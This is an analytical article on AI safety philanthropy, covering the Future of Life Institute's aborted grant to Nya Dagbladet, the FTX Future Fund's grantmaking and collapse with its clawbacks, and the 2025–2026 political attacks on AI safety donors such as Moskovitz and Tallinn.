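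The public evidence for the November rejection comes from FLI and its lawyers. It is consistent with the foundation having qualified for payment in October and FLI having paid nothing by mid-December. If FLI's account is right, an internal check stopped the money before any journalist asked about it. Expo made FLI explain itself in public. FLI then promised to ask unfamiliar organizations early on for more information about their staff and history, and to add more internal review and, in some cases, external review.

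Additional donors probably wouldn't have caught the mistake, because the offer was about 0.02% of FLI's assets at the end of 2021 and people who fund an institute rarely inspect grants that small. But a group that has to raise its budget every year has more reason to be careful, because a scandal could close it. FLI received only $21,898 in donations in 2022, so angry donors could withhold almost nothing.

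Outsiders also didn't know how large the gift was. In its January 2023 report on the affair, VICE World News described Buterin's gift as $25 million, less than 4% of its original value. FLI disclosed the full amount in a European filing that year, but few people noticed until Bordelon's article in March 2024.

A stronger internal rule on conflicts of interest would have helped more than another donor. Tegmark belonged to FLI's three-person grants team and signed the letter, although his brother wrote for the applicant's newspaper. FLI's statement does not mention him stepping aside. The board was also less independent than its size suggests, because FLI paid three of its five directors in 2022, including Tegmark.

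Weak vetting best explains why FLI offered Nya Dagbladet a grant. Much of Expo's evidence came from articles that the newspaper had published, and Tegmark, who is Swedish, could have read them. FLI said the newspaper downplayed its extremism, which was not evident from its website or proposal. That may explain a mistaken first impression, but a search of the newspaper's editorials should have corrected it before anyone promised money. Still, any foundation can misjudge an unfamiliar group, and Sweden's press authority had given Nya Dagbladet about $30,000 in 2021.

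FLI's reputational freedom may have weakened its vetting. FLI was open to media from across the political spectrum and noticed that Nya Dagbladet opposed stationing nuclear weapons in Sweden. It also explained that people use charged political labels so casually that many accusations of extremism are questionable. A donor to unpopular groups needs some of that skepticism because critics often exaggerate, but the same skepticism makes true accusations easier to dismiss. A foundation with exclusions as broad as Good Ventures' would probably have rejected Nya Dagbladet quickly, along with some harmless critics of the establishment. A more tolerant funder has to investigate applicants more thoroughly to get the same protection.

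Some of the bad publicity fell on people who had no part in the offer. VICE World News opened its report with Elon Musk's donations to FLI and asked Musk and Buterin for comment. Tegmark said that Musk had no role in FLI's grants and that none of his money would have gone to Nya Dagbladet. Moskovitz described this problem when he argued that an intermediary does not shield a donor from blame.

### The March 2023 pause letter

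Two months after the exposure, FLI published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. According to Longterm Wiki, the letter received more than 33,000 signatures, but the AI companies did not pause.

There is little sign that the Nya Dagbladet affair damaged the letter. Bordelon credits the letter with spurring debate in Washington and London. Later that year Tegmark testified at a Senate forum and played a major part in Britain's AI safety summit, while the United Nations appointed Tallinn to its AI advisory body. Bordelon's article quotes criticism of FLI at length but does not mention Nya Dagbladet. The critics objected that FLI's fears were speculative and distracted from present harms such as discrimination, and that licensing rules could protect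 the largest AI companies from competition.

An unknown number of people may have refused to sign the letter or meet FLI because of the affair. But in terms of the earlier worked example, the scandal happened and seems to have destroyed only a small fraction of FLI's work. The result might have been different if FLI had paid the grant, because opponents of the letter could have said that its publisher financed a pro-Nazi website, and the due diligence that FLI cited in its defense would have failed.

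### Buterin's objections to FLI's direction

In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from FLI. According to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, he wrote that FLI had originally shown him a plan covering biological, nuclear and AI risks, and efforts to promote peace and help people know the truth. He thought it had since turned to large-scale political and cultural advocacy on AI. He feared that coordinated political action with so much money "can easily lead to unintended outcomes", including authoritarian and fragile solutions.

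Buterin's main example was FLI's approach to biological risk, which he described as building refusals into AI models and DNA synthesis machines. He argued that people can get around such restrictions, and that a movement that relies on them may end up wanting to ban open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify) and then to help one trusted company dominate the world. Two years earlier, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell had made a related complaint to Bordelon, that limits on open-source models could entrench the leading firms. Buterin still praised some of FLI's work, calling the Pro-Human AI Declaration a good philosophical path forward.

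FLI had reasonable grounds to change its plans. It made its proposal to Buterin more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and ignoring the next five years of AI progress would have served its mission badly. But an unconditional gift leaves the decision to change plans entirely to the recipient. Buterin could criticize FLI in public, as anyone could, and decline to give again, which matters little to an institute with an endowment.

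He could have kept more control by giving the money in installments. If he had made ten yearly payments of $50 million, he could have stopped in 2026 with about half the money still not given. FLI would have had to keep him satisfied throughout, and would have lost much of the independence the gift gave it. Tallinn has given FLI far less, but as a director he can vote on its decisions and object to them without threatening to withhold money. He was on the board when FLI made its offer to Nya Dagbladet, but his presence did not prevent it.

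## The FTX Future Fund: when nobody examined the donor

The Future of Life Institute received its money all at once and kept most of its independence. Groups that relied on the FTX Future Fund received only part of what they expected, and some later had to return money. The fund's main donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund operated for less than nine months in 2022, until FTX collapsed, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fund's staff had examined its grants, though quickly, but the charities that took the money knew little about where it came from.

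### A fund built for speed

When the fund launched in February 2022, it announced that it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, led a team of four that included Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. They wanted to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and their interests included AI, pandemics, economic growth and space governance.

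By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments, roughly 17 a week, worth about $132 million in total. Its June 2022 update groups them by how the fund found them.

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open applications | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 |
| The fund's own staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |

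Regranting means giving individuals a budget to award to projects they choose. FTX Future Fund's *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) announced a first group of 21 regrantors, and by April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Regrantors sent each proposed grant to the fund, whose staff checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based partly on how much they gave away and partly on the quality of their grants.

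The main advantage of regranting was local knowledge. The fund's staff thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects that regrantors found. For example, one regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended paying him to work on biosecurity. The fund agreed within a day, so he could turn down an expiring offer from a law firm.

Still, the fund risked less on regrantors' judgment than the number of grants suggests. It estimated that about 80% of the regranted money went to projects it would probably have funded anyway, so only about $6 million depended on trusting the regrantors. More than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant.

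### What the fund paid for

Some of the grants were unusual. The fund gave $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship, which offered scholarships to talented high school students, and $100,000 for a contest that rewarded criticism of effective altruism. It invested $1 million in Manifold, the betting website whose conference later caused trouble for Lightcone. It also put $140,000 into research on destroying viruses with electromagnetic radiation.

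The Future Fund supported much less advocacy. A $1 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists paid for two people to work on skilled immigration and AI policy for three years, and Longview Philanthropy received $15 million for its own grantmaking, including on nuclear weapons policy. Neither grant resembles funding for the Center for AI Policy's lobbying or MIRI's campaign to halt AI development.

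It is also hard to show that slower funders had refused this work. When a reader asked what the Future Fund would add to Open Philanthropy, the fund's team replied that the two organizations' work was "highly continuous" and their worldviews very similar. The team expected to add new ways of finding projects and more people to evaluate them. The fund is therefore better evidence about speed than about reputational freedom.

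The Future Fund gave AI about $20 million of its first $132 million, or 15%, which was less than it gave to either biological risks or effective altruism itself. It was therefore not a concentrated donor as this reference uses the term. If Bankman-Fried was freer than Moskovitz to fund odd projects, the reason was not that he supported a narrower set of causes.

### The collapse and the unpaid promises

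On November 10, 2022, as FTX was failing, the fund's team resigned. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022), they said they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded the grants. They expected many promised grants to go unpaid. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

FTX's collapse hurt the finances of one grantee, Effective Ventures. Its two charities, one British and one American, housed about a dozen projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the career advice group 80,000 Hours. Zach Robinson, who became head of the American charity after the collapse, described the damage in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024). Some projects had already spent money that FTX had promised but not sent, so they were in effect using general funds that nobody had assigned to them.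 Effective Ventures had also counted on receiving millions more over the following years.

It then faced a clawback, a demand by a bankrupt company's administrators for money the company paid out before it failed. The administrators collect this money for the people the company owes, in this case including FTX's customers. American bankruptcy law generally lets them challenge payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy, and state laws often extend this to four. They can recover a payment if the company made it to cheat its creditors, or if the company was insolvent and received too little in return.

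A charity could have to return FTX's money even if it had done nothing wrong. A shop that sold FTX a desk in good faith at a fair price could keep the payment, because FTX had received something of equal value. But a charity gave FTX nothing it could resell in return for a gift, so good faith alone was a weak defense.

Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reports that the two charities paid the estate $26,786,503, which was all they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American charity paid about $22.5 million and the British one about $4.2 million. In return, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019, some of which was too old to recover easily. Lightcone, by comparison, repaid about half of what it had received.

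A clawback can therefore do more harm than a cancelled grant. A group loses future income when a donor stops giving, but if the donor also goes bankrupt, the group may have to repay grant money it spent on last year's salaries, which it can't ask its employees to return.

### Two kinds of scrutiny

People can scrutinize a grant by asking whether the project is worthwhile and who it could hurt, or scrutinize the donor by asking where the money comes from, whether the donor can keep a promise, and how the donor treats people. For Tallinn, the S-process covers only the grants, and the criticisms of FLI's offer to Nya Dagbladet concerned only the proposed grant.

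The Future Fund vetted grants quickly, and its vetting had weaknesses. Its staff screened regrantors' choices for conflicts of interest, but its own leaders had conflicts too. Fortune (2022) reported that Longview listed both Beckstead and MacAskill as advisors when it received $15 million from the fund. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that about $33 million of the more than $160 million the fund gave, or about a fifth, went to organizations connected to MacAskill. An outside evaluator would have made these grants easier to defend, though the connections do not show that the grants were bad.

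However, better scrutiny of grants would not have prevented the collapse, because the customers' money would have been missing even if every grant had gone to an excellent project.

Almost nobody had the job of examining the donor. One of the few attempts came from university administrators. An employee of the University of California, Santa Cruz, commented on the launch announcement to ask for the foundation's full name and address, and for proof of its legal existence and charitable status. Readers voted the comment down, and the employee seems to have had to ask again months later. Such paperwork would not have exposed a fraud at FTX, but the reaction suggests that asking a generous donor for any evidence was unusual.

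### The warnings about Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried started a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017. TIME reports that four executives confronted him in April 2018 with a document accusing him of gross negligence and of misreporting numbers. He refused to leave, and they resigned along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. According to TIME's sources, people then warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy that he was dishonest. None of those who gave the warnings said they had described a specific crime or foreseen a fraud on this scale. Prosecutors said the fraud began in 2019.

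*Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024) gives a milder account. MacAskill had heard that Bankman-Fried was reckless, managed people badly and took too much risk. But the people who left had also predicted that Alameda would fail. When Alameda and FTX appeared to succeed, he took this as a sign that those people had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Some of them later advised the Future Fund, accepted its grants or traded on FTX. MacAskill asked several former employees and investors to check his account, and they told him it was accurate.

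Financial success was poor evidence of honesty, though, because a fraud also looks successful until it fails. The critics' willingness to work with Bankman-Fried again was also weak evidence that they trusted him. As a commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out, people who stayed close to FTX stayed close to its money, and those who kept away suffered professionally.

Another former employee thinks the warning signs were less clear than TIME suggests. Ben West, who quit Alameda in 2018, wrote in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* (2023) that Bankman-Fried had been a bad chief executive but had let West tell job candidates not to join. West agreed that the firm's accounting was poor and thought people could have made a better prediction from that. West preferred that charities rely on default checks, whatever a donor's reputation, rather than on somebody noticing bad signs and becoming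 nearly certain of them.

Commenting on MacAskill's post, Jonas V reported that in November 2021 he had predicted a 10% chance per year that FTX would lose customers' funds. He had been thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud. In March 2022 he lowered the figure to 5%. He had described several of his concerns to someone who later forgot most of them.

A 10% annual risk of collapse should have changed how grantees planned, even if they did not suspect fraud. Over three years, the chance of a collapse was 27%. If a collapse would end all further payments, a promise of $1 million a year for three years was worth about $2.4 million on average, and less once a group allowed for clawbacks. A group could reasonably accept such a promise, but it could not reasonably spend the money before it arrived.

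### Would a multi-cause foundation have caught it?

A foundation's board and staff normally examine applicants, not the business that made the founder rich. Good Ventures' board could not have audited FTX. Karnofsky, who worked at Open Philanthropy, gave no public warning, although TIME lists him among the people who heard the concerns about Bankman-Fried. He was not responsible for vetting Bankman-Fried, who was funding a separate organization.

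Effective Ventures is a closer test, because it had many unrelated projects to protect. Before the collapse, it already had a policy on checking donors, though Robinson was unsure how much effort anyone had put into it. Two of its trustees, Beckstead and MacAskill, also worked with the FTX Foundation. Having a lot to lose did not make the charity cautious, perhaps because its board oversaw so many projects that nobody had enough time for any one of them.

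Professional investors and auditors also missed the fraud. After taking over the bankrupt company, John Ray said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls," as Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported. Robinson doubts that even the stricter checks Effective Ventures has since adopted would have caught the fraud, because uncovering it would have required at least an expert financial audit.

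Good Ventures had a different protection because its money was already set aside. By 2018 its foundation held about $2.1 billion in a range of stocks, and it could still have paid its grantees if Moskovitz's other wealth had disappeared. The Future Fund's promises depended on FTX continuing to prosper. A grantee can ask whether the money is already in a foundation without judging the donor's character, and in this case the answer would have been more useful than most rumors.

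### Who else was harmed

The harm reached donors who had no part in FTX. Moskovitz had welcomed FTX's arrival as a sign that more large donors would follow, but he recalled in 2024 that outsiders lumped him in with its founder. This is the clearest case of one AI safety donor damaging another's reputation, and the cause was the donor's conduct rather than a controversial grant.

In the 2024 forum discussion of Good Ventures' cuts, one participant argued that a big harm of the FTX episode was how quickly money had gone to projects that looked bad and, in their opinion, were bad. They thought this had hurt Open Philanthropy's image too. They did not name the projects. Manifold might be one, but its disputed conference took place long after the fund had closed. Slower grantmaking might have avoided some embarrassing projects, but the fraud caused far more bad publicity.

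The charities also improved the donor's reputation. FTX used the language of doing good in its advertising, and in 2022 MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried in a text message to Elon Musk. One commenter on MacAskill's post argued that the effective altruism movement was among Bankman-Fried's victims. Another, Ryan Carey, replied that the movement had contributed to the fraud by supplying people, investment, favorable publicity and a philosophy that could excuse it. Both can be true, because a charity that sincerely praises a donor still makes him easier to trust.

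TIME, citing Semafor, reports that Tallinn lent Alameda $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether in the firm's early days. The loan predates FTX and does not suggest that he knew of any wrongdoing, but it makes him a poor example of a donor unconnected to the affair.

Defenders of donors who are free to fund unconventional groups can fairly reply that the fraud is weak evidence against such donors. Bankman-Fried's customers would have lost just as much if he had given the money to malaria charities, and a donor can be honest while funding groups that others avoid. The case doesn't show that unconventional grants made him dishonest or that more conventional ones would have exposed him.

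The reply does not remove the problem of dependence. If only one or two donors will pay for a group's work, its leaders have a strong reason not to ask where the money comes from. A group that Good Ventures won't fund has fewer alternatives, so it may be less willing to question a donor who says yes. *How could we have avoided this* (2022) points out that by 2022 people already knew Bankman-Fried held a very high proportion of the movement's total wealth, so they could have prepared for his failure without predicting its cause.

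### What has changed

Effective Ventures now checks the background of anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000. It keeps a list of people whose money it won't accept, and it considers donors' character as well as any legal record. At least one project decided not to approach a donor because of the new process. The main weakness is that the screening tool relies largely on existing investigations and reports, so a fraudster nobody has caught may pass.

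The financial reforms are more likely to help. Effective Ventures set rules for when projects may spend money and required them to hold reserves. It also decided to split the projects into independent organizations, so that a claim over one project's donor would not threaten the others. While the projects shared a legal structure, one employee's mistake could have exposed all of them to a lawsuit, so even those with nothing to say about FTX had faced limits on their public statements.

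These reforms cover one group of charities. An investigation by the law firm Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud, but the charities never published the investigation's details. Robinson decided against a broader public inquiry, doubting that it would reveal much or persuade skeptics. Other organizations therefore have to learn from news reports, court records and the recollections of people involved.

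After FTX collapsed, the field at first depended more on a single donor, Good Ventures, which was again by far the largest. Its withdrawal from several areas in 2024 showed that a solvent and honest donor can also leave grantees short of money. More donors have arrived since then, and regranting has returned on Lightcone Commons. Evaluators there assess projects, so grantees cannot learn from their assessments whether a donor's fortune is sound.

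## Political attacks on AI safety donors in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, officials in Washington were attacking AI safety's remaining donors for funding the field at all. Bankman-Fried, by contrast, had faced few questions about the source of his money while he was giving it away. The attacks help show whether a multi-cause foundation can protect itself by avoiding controversial grants, and whether a donor who gives mainly to one cause, such as Tallinn, escapes scrutiny.

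### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks blamed a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, including Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Sacks, a venture capitalist who opposes regulating AI, claimed that Open Philanthropy had funded a worldwide publicity campaign.

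He cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap is poor evidence about donors, because the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these billionaires talk about.

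Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture and has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with catastrophic AI risk. She traced much of their money to a small circle that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest source. She was right that the money is concentrated, as Coefficient Giving itself has acknowledged, but that does not show that these donors created the public's worries about AI.

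The total of over $1 billion is also less reliable than it sounds. In a post on X, preserved on the page *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Adding it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The $665 million was Buterin's one gift of Shiba Inu coins, so between 43% and 57% of the money came from a gift whose full value the institute never realized.

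In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a larger map totaling $2.879 billion, including projected giving. It attributed about 71% of this, or $2 billion, to Coefficient Giving. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* counts $336 million in AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving since 2017. Adding another $400 million for 2025 brings that to under $750 million, so most of the $2 billion must be either money Coefficient Giving had not yet given by the end of 2025 or grants for other work. The same newsletter puts SFF's giving since 2019 at $150 million, which would be about 5% of the map's total.

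Open Philanthropy answered Sacks by pointing to its other programs. A spokesperson told Roytburg that so much of the foundation's work focused on technology and science because they had greatly improved people's lives, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks. A foundation that pays for scientific research can deny being hostile to technology more convincingly than a donor like Tallinn, who mostly funds warnings about AI.

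### The Bull Moose Project's $5.9 billion

In spring 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, cited those other programs to attack the foundation. Its paper *The $43 Billion Machine* describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic that has "deployed" $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion.

About 86% of that combined sum has not been given yet. Anthropic's seven co-founders promised in January 2026 to donate 80% of their wealth but named no recipients. The $37.8 billion is an estimate based on their reported shareholdings.

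The $5.9 billion appears to include $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which Bull Moose's summary does not divide by cause. That is close to all of Coefficient Giving's grants since 2014, which Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* puts at more than $4 billion. About 8% of that total, or $336 million, went to AI safety. Even if the Bull Moose figure also covers the $400 million from 2025, at least four fifths of the $3.9 billion went to other causes, such as malaria prevention, farm animals and housing. On these figures, more than half of the $5.9 billion went to causes other than AI safety.

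The group's press release, Buzzetti's *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, was even less careful. It rounded the sum up to $6 billion and described all of it as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes", which would include money for mosquito nets. Both documents report that 99.8% of political donations went to Democrats, but in the summary the figure covers $611 million from the whole network, while in the press release it covers only donations from Anthropic's founders, board and employees.

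Coefficient Giving's health and housing work made it look like a bigger and more political AI funder, which is the reverse of the usual fear. If the Bull Moose Project had counted only AI safety grants, its figure for Coefficient Giving would have been between $336 million and about $740 million. A donor that funds only AI safety avoids this problem because critics have no other grants to add to its total.

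### The Pentagon joins in

The attacks intensified in September 2026, when the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called its ideology "dangerous".

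None of these statements concerned a particular grant. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just issued warnings about AI, and Trump had rejected an international slowdown. Forlini describes the campaign as a way to discredit worries about AI before they led to legislation, and says the movement was an easy target because of its members' politics. In a 2024 survey, 70% of members leaned left, and hostile social media posts focused on some members' support for open borders.

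The campaign does not seem to have reassured the public. A Politico poll reported by Forlini found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That summer's hacking incidents could explain their concern, so the poll doesn't show that the attacks backfired.

Harm to relations with officials is harder to measure. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a new federal body called the Super Intelligence Force put Michael in charge of setting up a system for reporting AI incidents. Safety groups that want to help design it will have to deal with Michael, who has described a movement that many of them come from as dangerous. A group funded only by Tallinn could face the same difficulty, because Michael's attack was on the movement and did not depend on who its donors were.

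### Who pays the critics

Some of the critics also have wealthy backers. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million. The New York Post's coverage of the Bull Moose report quoted the head of Build American AI, which campaigns for a single national AI policy, without saying who funded the group.

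Build American AI is an arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC whose contributors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the AI company Perplexity. The super PAC raised $125 million in 2025, almost four times what SFF recommended that year. Marketers working for Build American AI offered influencers up to $5,000 per video to present China's AI progress as a threat.

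There is no evidence that AI companies paid for the Bull Moose report, and its arithmetic is misleading regardless of who funded it. Still, the money makes the attacks on AI safety donors look more like one side of a lobbying fight than an outsider's exposé. Leading the Future, which is on the same side, reported in October 2026 that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter.

Advocates of regulation have also kept donors secret. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards and does not have to disclose its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticized this secrecy, noting that the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Public First's largest disclosed individual donor, who gave $500,000, thought the arrangement was standard. It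 may be, but critics can still fairly object to the secrecy, and no published grant database would resolve that objection.

### Official inquiries

The Bull Moose Project offered to brief policymakers and regulators, but no congressional inquiry in 2026 seems to have targeted Moskovitz, Tallinn or their AI safety grantees. Congress did investigate nonprofits' funding. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Six Key Moments* (2026) describes a February hearing on foreign influence and reports that the committee had referred eleven tax-exempt organizations to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The committee was mainly concerned with groups allegedly linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

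AI soon became part of that investigation. In June, Sen. Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts to turn Americans against data centers (Office of Sen. Tom Cotton, 2026). Six House members made a similar request in July (Office of Rep. Lance Gooden, 2026). They named Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds socialist groups, but not Tallinn or Moskovitz. Nomani and Mizell (2026) reported in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* that two House committee chairmen urged the IRS in September to examine nonprofits that opposed data centers.

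The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's tracker, *Congressional Investigations*, lists about two dozen actions between mid-March and mid-May 2026. They involved universities, Planned Parenthood, the Democratic fundraising platform ActBlue and many others, but no AI safety donor. The tracker covers only selected investigations and would miss confidential ones.

Officials interested in AI mostly targeted companies. In May the House Oversight Committee (2026) questioned OpenAI's Sam Altman about his personal investments, including a fusion company in which he had reportedly proposed that OpenAI invest $500 million. In October the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records of safety incidents, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). AI safety donors faced harsh criticism, which is much less burdensome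 than a subpoena.

### Tallinn's foreign money

Critics of foreign money singled out donors other than Tallinn, though he seems an obvious target as an Estonian who pays American groups to lobby for restrictions on an American industry. Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), which Gooden's letter cites, concentrates on Chinese and Russian state media, Singham's network, the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the Oak Foundation, which a British billionaire founded.

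Estonia's membership in NATO can't explain why Tallinn was spared, because Wyss and Oak also come from friendly countries and were attacked. Tallinn may have been spared partly because SFF's giving is smaller. Wyss's two organizations have put about $700 million into American nonprofits, and Oak has given more than $750 million over a decade, compared with SFF's $150 million. Wyss and Oak also support environmental groups opposed to data centers, which were the institute's main concern.

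Tallinn's protection may not last. In his letter, Gooden asks whether groups that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents. One of SFF's grantees, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, works on the security of advanced chips, a closely related subject. An inquiry could reach that grantee even if no one in Congress had heard of SFF.

Most of the serious criticism of Tallinn concerns his investment in Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* calls him the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies, and says an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects including its rating method. SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. The newsletter argues that an investor in a drug company who funded the institute testing its drugs would have to disclose the conflict, even if the tests were harsh. This criticism is better founded than anything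 in the Bull Moose summary, but it has attracted much less attention.

Other coverage has been friendly. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, described Tallinn as "much more obscure" than Elon Musk, though Tallinn had arguably done more about the danger from AI. By 2026 he was on TIME's list of leading philanthropists, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*.

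### Careful grants did not prevent attacks

Critics have attacked Moskovitz over grants that a cautious foundation would consider safe. The clearest example is the Horizon fellowships for technology specialists in government. Even Habryka thought Horizon was careful to look neutral.

In November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* presented Horizon's fellowship program as a way for the effective altruism movement to gain power. One of its examples was a fellow in the office of Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who later proposed limits on chip exports. Horizon's work with both parties had thus given the conservative newspaper material for its story. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows held a wide range of views and that some were skeptical of effective altruism.

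Grants to conservatives did not change Moskovitz's image either. Coefficient Giving has given $976,000 to the right-of-center Foundation for American Innovation, according to The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality*. That is more than SFF recommended for the group in 2025. The article still introduces Moskovitz as a major Democratic donor and mentions the $38 million he gave to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris.

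These attacks make little use of the areas Good Ventures left in 2024, such as shrimp welfare. This is more likely because critics of AI regulation did not need those areas for their attacks than because leaving them protected Good Ventures. The old grants are still on the public record, and a critic willing to count fifteen years of health spending could easily have cited them.

This affects the earlier example, in which a foundation declined a $1 million grant because of a 2% chance of scandal. Only scandals that would not have happened without the grant count against it. If opponents would have attacked the foundation anyway in half of those cases, the added risk is 1%. The expected loss then falls from $1 million to $500,000, and the grant breaks even if it is worth $1.5 million. Political hostility could also raise the risk, because a hostile official who is already searching a foundation's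 grants is more likely to find and publicize an embarrassing one.

### What best predicts an attack

Moskovitz is both the field's largest donor and a major supporter of Democrats, so it is hard to tell whether he is attacked for the size of his giving or for his party politics. Looking at whom the Bull Moose summary includes and leaves out helps to separate the two explanations.

| Donor | Known support for AI safety | American party politics | In the Bull Moose summary? |
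|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $400 million in 2025, through Coefficient Giving | $135 million, all to Democrats | Yes, at the center |
| Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings | Not among the donors Roytburg lists | Major Democratic donors | Yes |
| Jaan Tallinn | About $29 million in 2025 | None reported | No |
| Vitalik Buterin | One gift valued at $666 million | None reported | No, though it names the Future of Life Institute |
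| Elon Musk | Early donor to the Future of Life Institute | Major Republican donor in 2024 | No |

Hastings might appear because he joined Anthropic's board in 2025. But the summary is presented as covering Anthropic's investors too, and it omits Tallinn, who led one of the company's early funding rounds. It also omits Musk, who signed the 2023 pause letter and is far more visible than any of the others. Party politics fits the choice of names better than visibility or the amount given to AI safety.

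The evidence from journalism grants is similar. The Tarbell Center, which pays for reporters to cover AI, has several funders, but The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* traces the money to Moskovitz, whom it calls a "left-wing tech billionaire". Amuse on X's *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It* also lists Tallinn's fund, SFF, and the Future of Life Institute, so partisan writers are aware of Tallinn's fund, though it makes a less useful target for them.

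Critics who aren't campaigning for a party focus more on how much donors gave. Weiss-Blatt's work ranks donors, including Tallinn and Buterin, by amount. Groups with a high public profile also attract attention themselves. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarizes a Washington Post investigation of media campaigns by ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation, which had recruited online personalities to warn about superintelligence.

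A donor's choice of grants is the weakest predictor of attacks. SFF funded MIRI, Lightcone and several lobbying groups, all of which a cautious foundation might avoid, yet it drew few attacks. These are only a few cases, and a scandal at one of those groups could change the pattern. But Tallinn seems to have been attacked less mostly because he has a smaller budget and keeps his distance from American parties. A donor who gave only to AI safety, but gave as much as Moskovitz and supported Democrats as generously, would probably have been attacked as often.

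### Whether donors changed their giving

No donor has publicly cut its AI safety grants because of the attacks. Coefficient Giving expected its AI grants to grow in 2026, and Moskovitz personally gave $10 million to MIRI a few months after Sacks's post. He later joined Tallinn in funding Lightcone and PauseAI. His choice of these groups suggests that the attacks did not make him more afraid of controversy.

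Good Ventures became open again to funding more conservative AI policy groups in October 2025, a month before Sacks's post, so it was not responding to the post. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving later in November, but this was probably not a response either, because a new name takes months to prepare. The new name did not stop critics from identifying the organization, since the Bull Moose Project, The Dossier and Amuse on X all mention the old one.

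Some changes in grantmaking would be hard to detect. A grantmaker may have rejected a proposal this year because of how it would look in a hostile report, and neither the applicant nor the public would know why.

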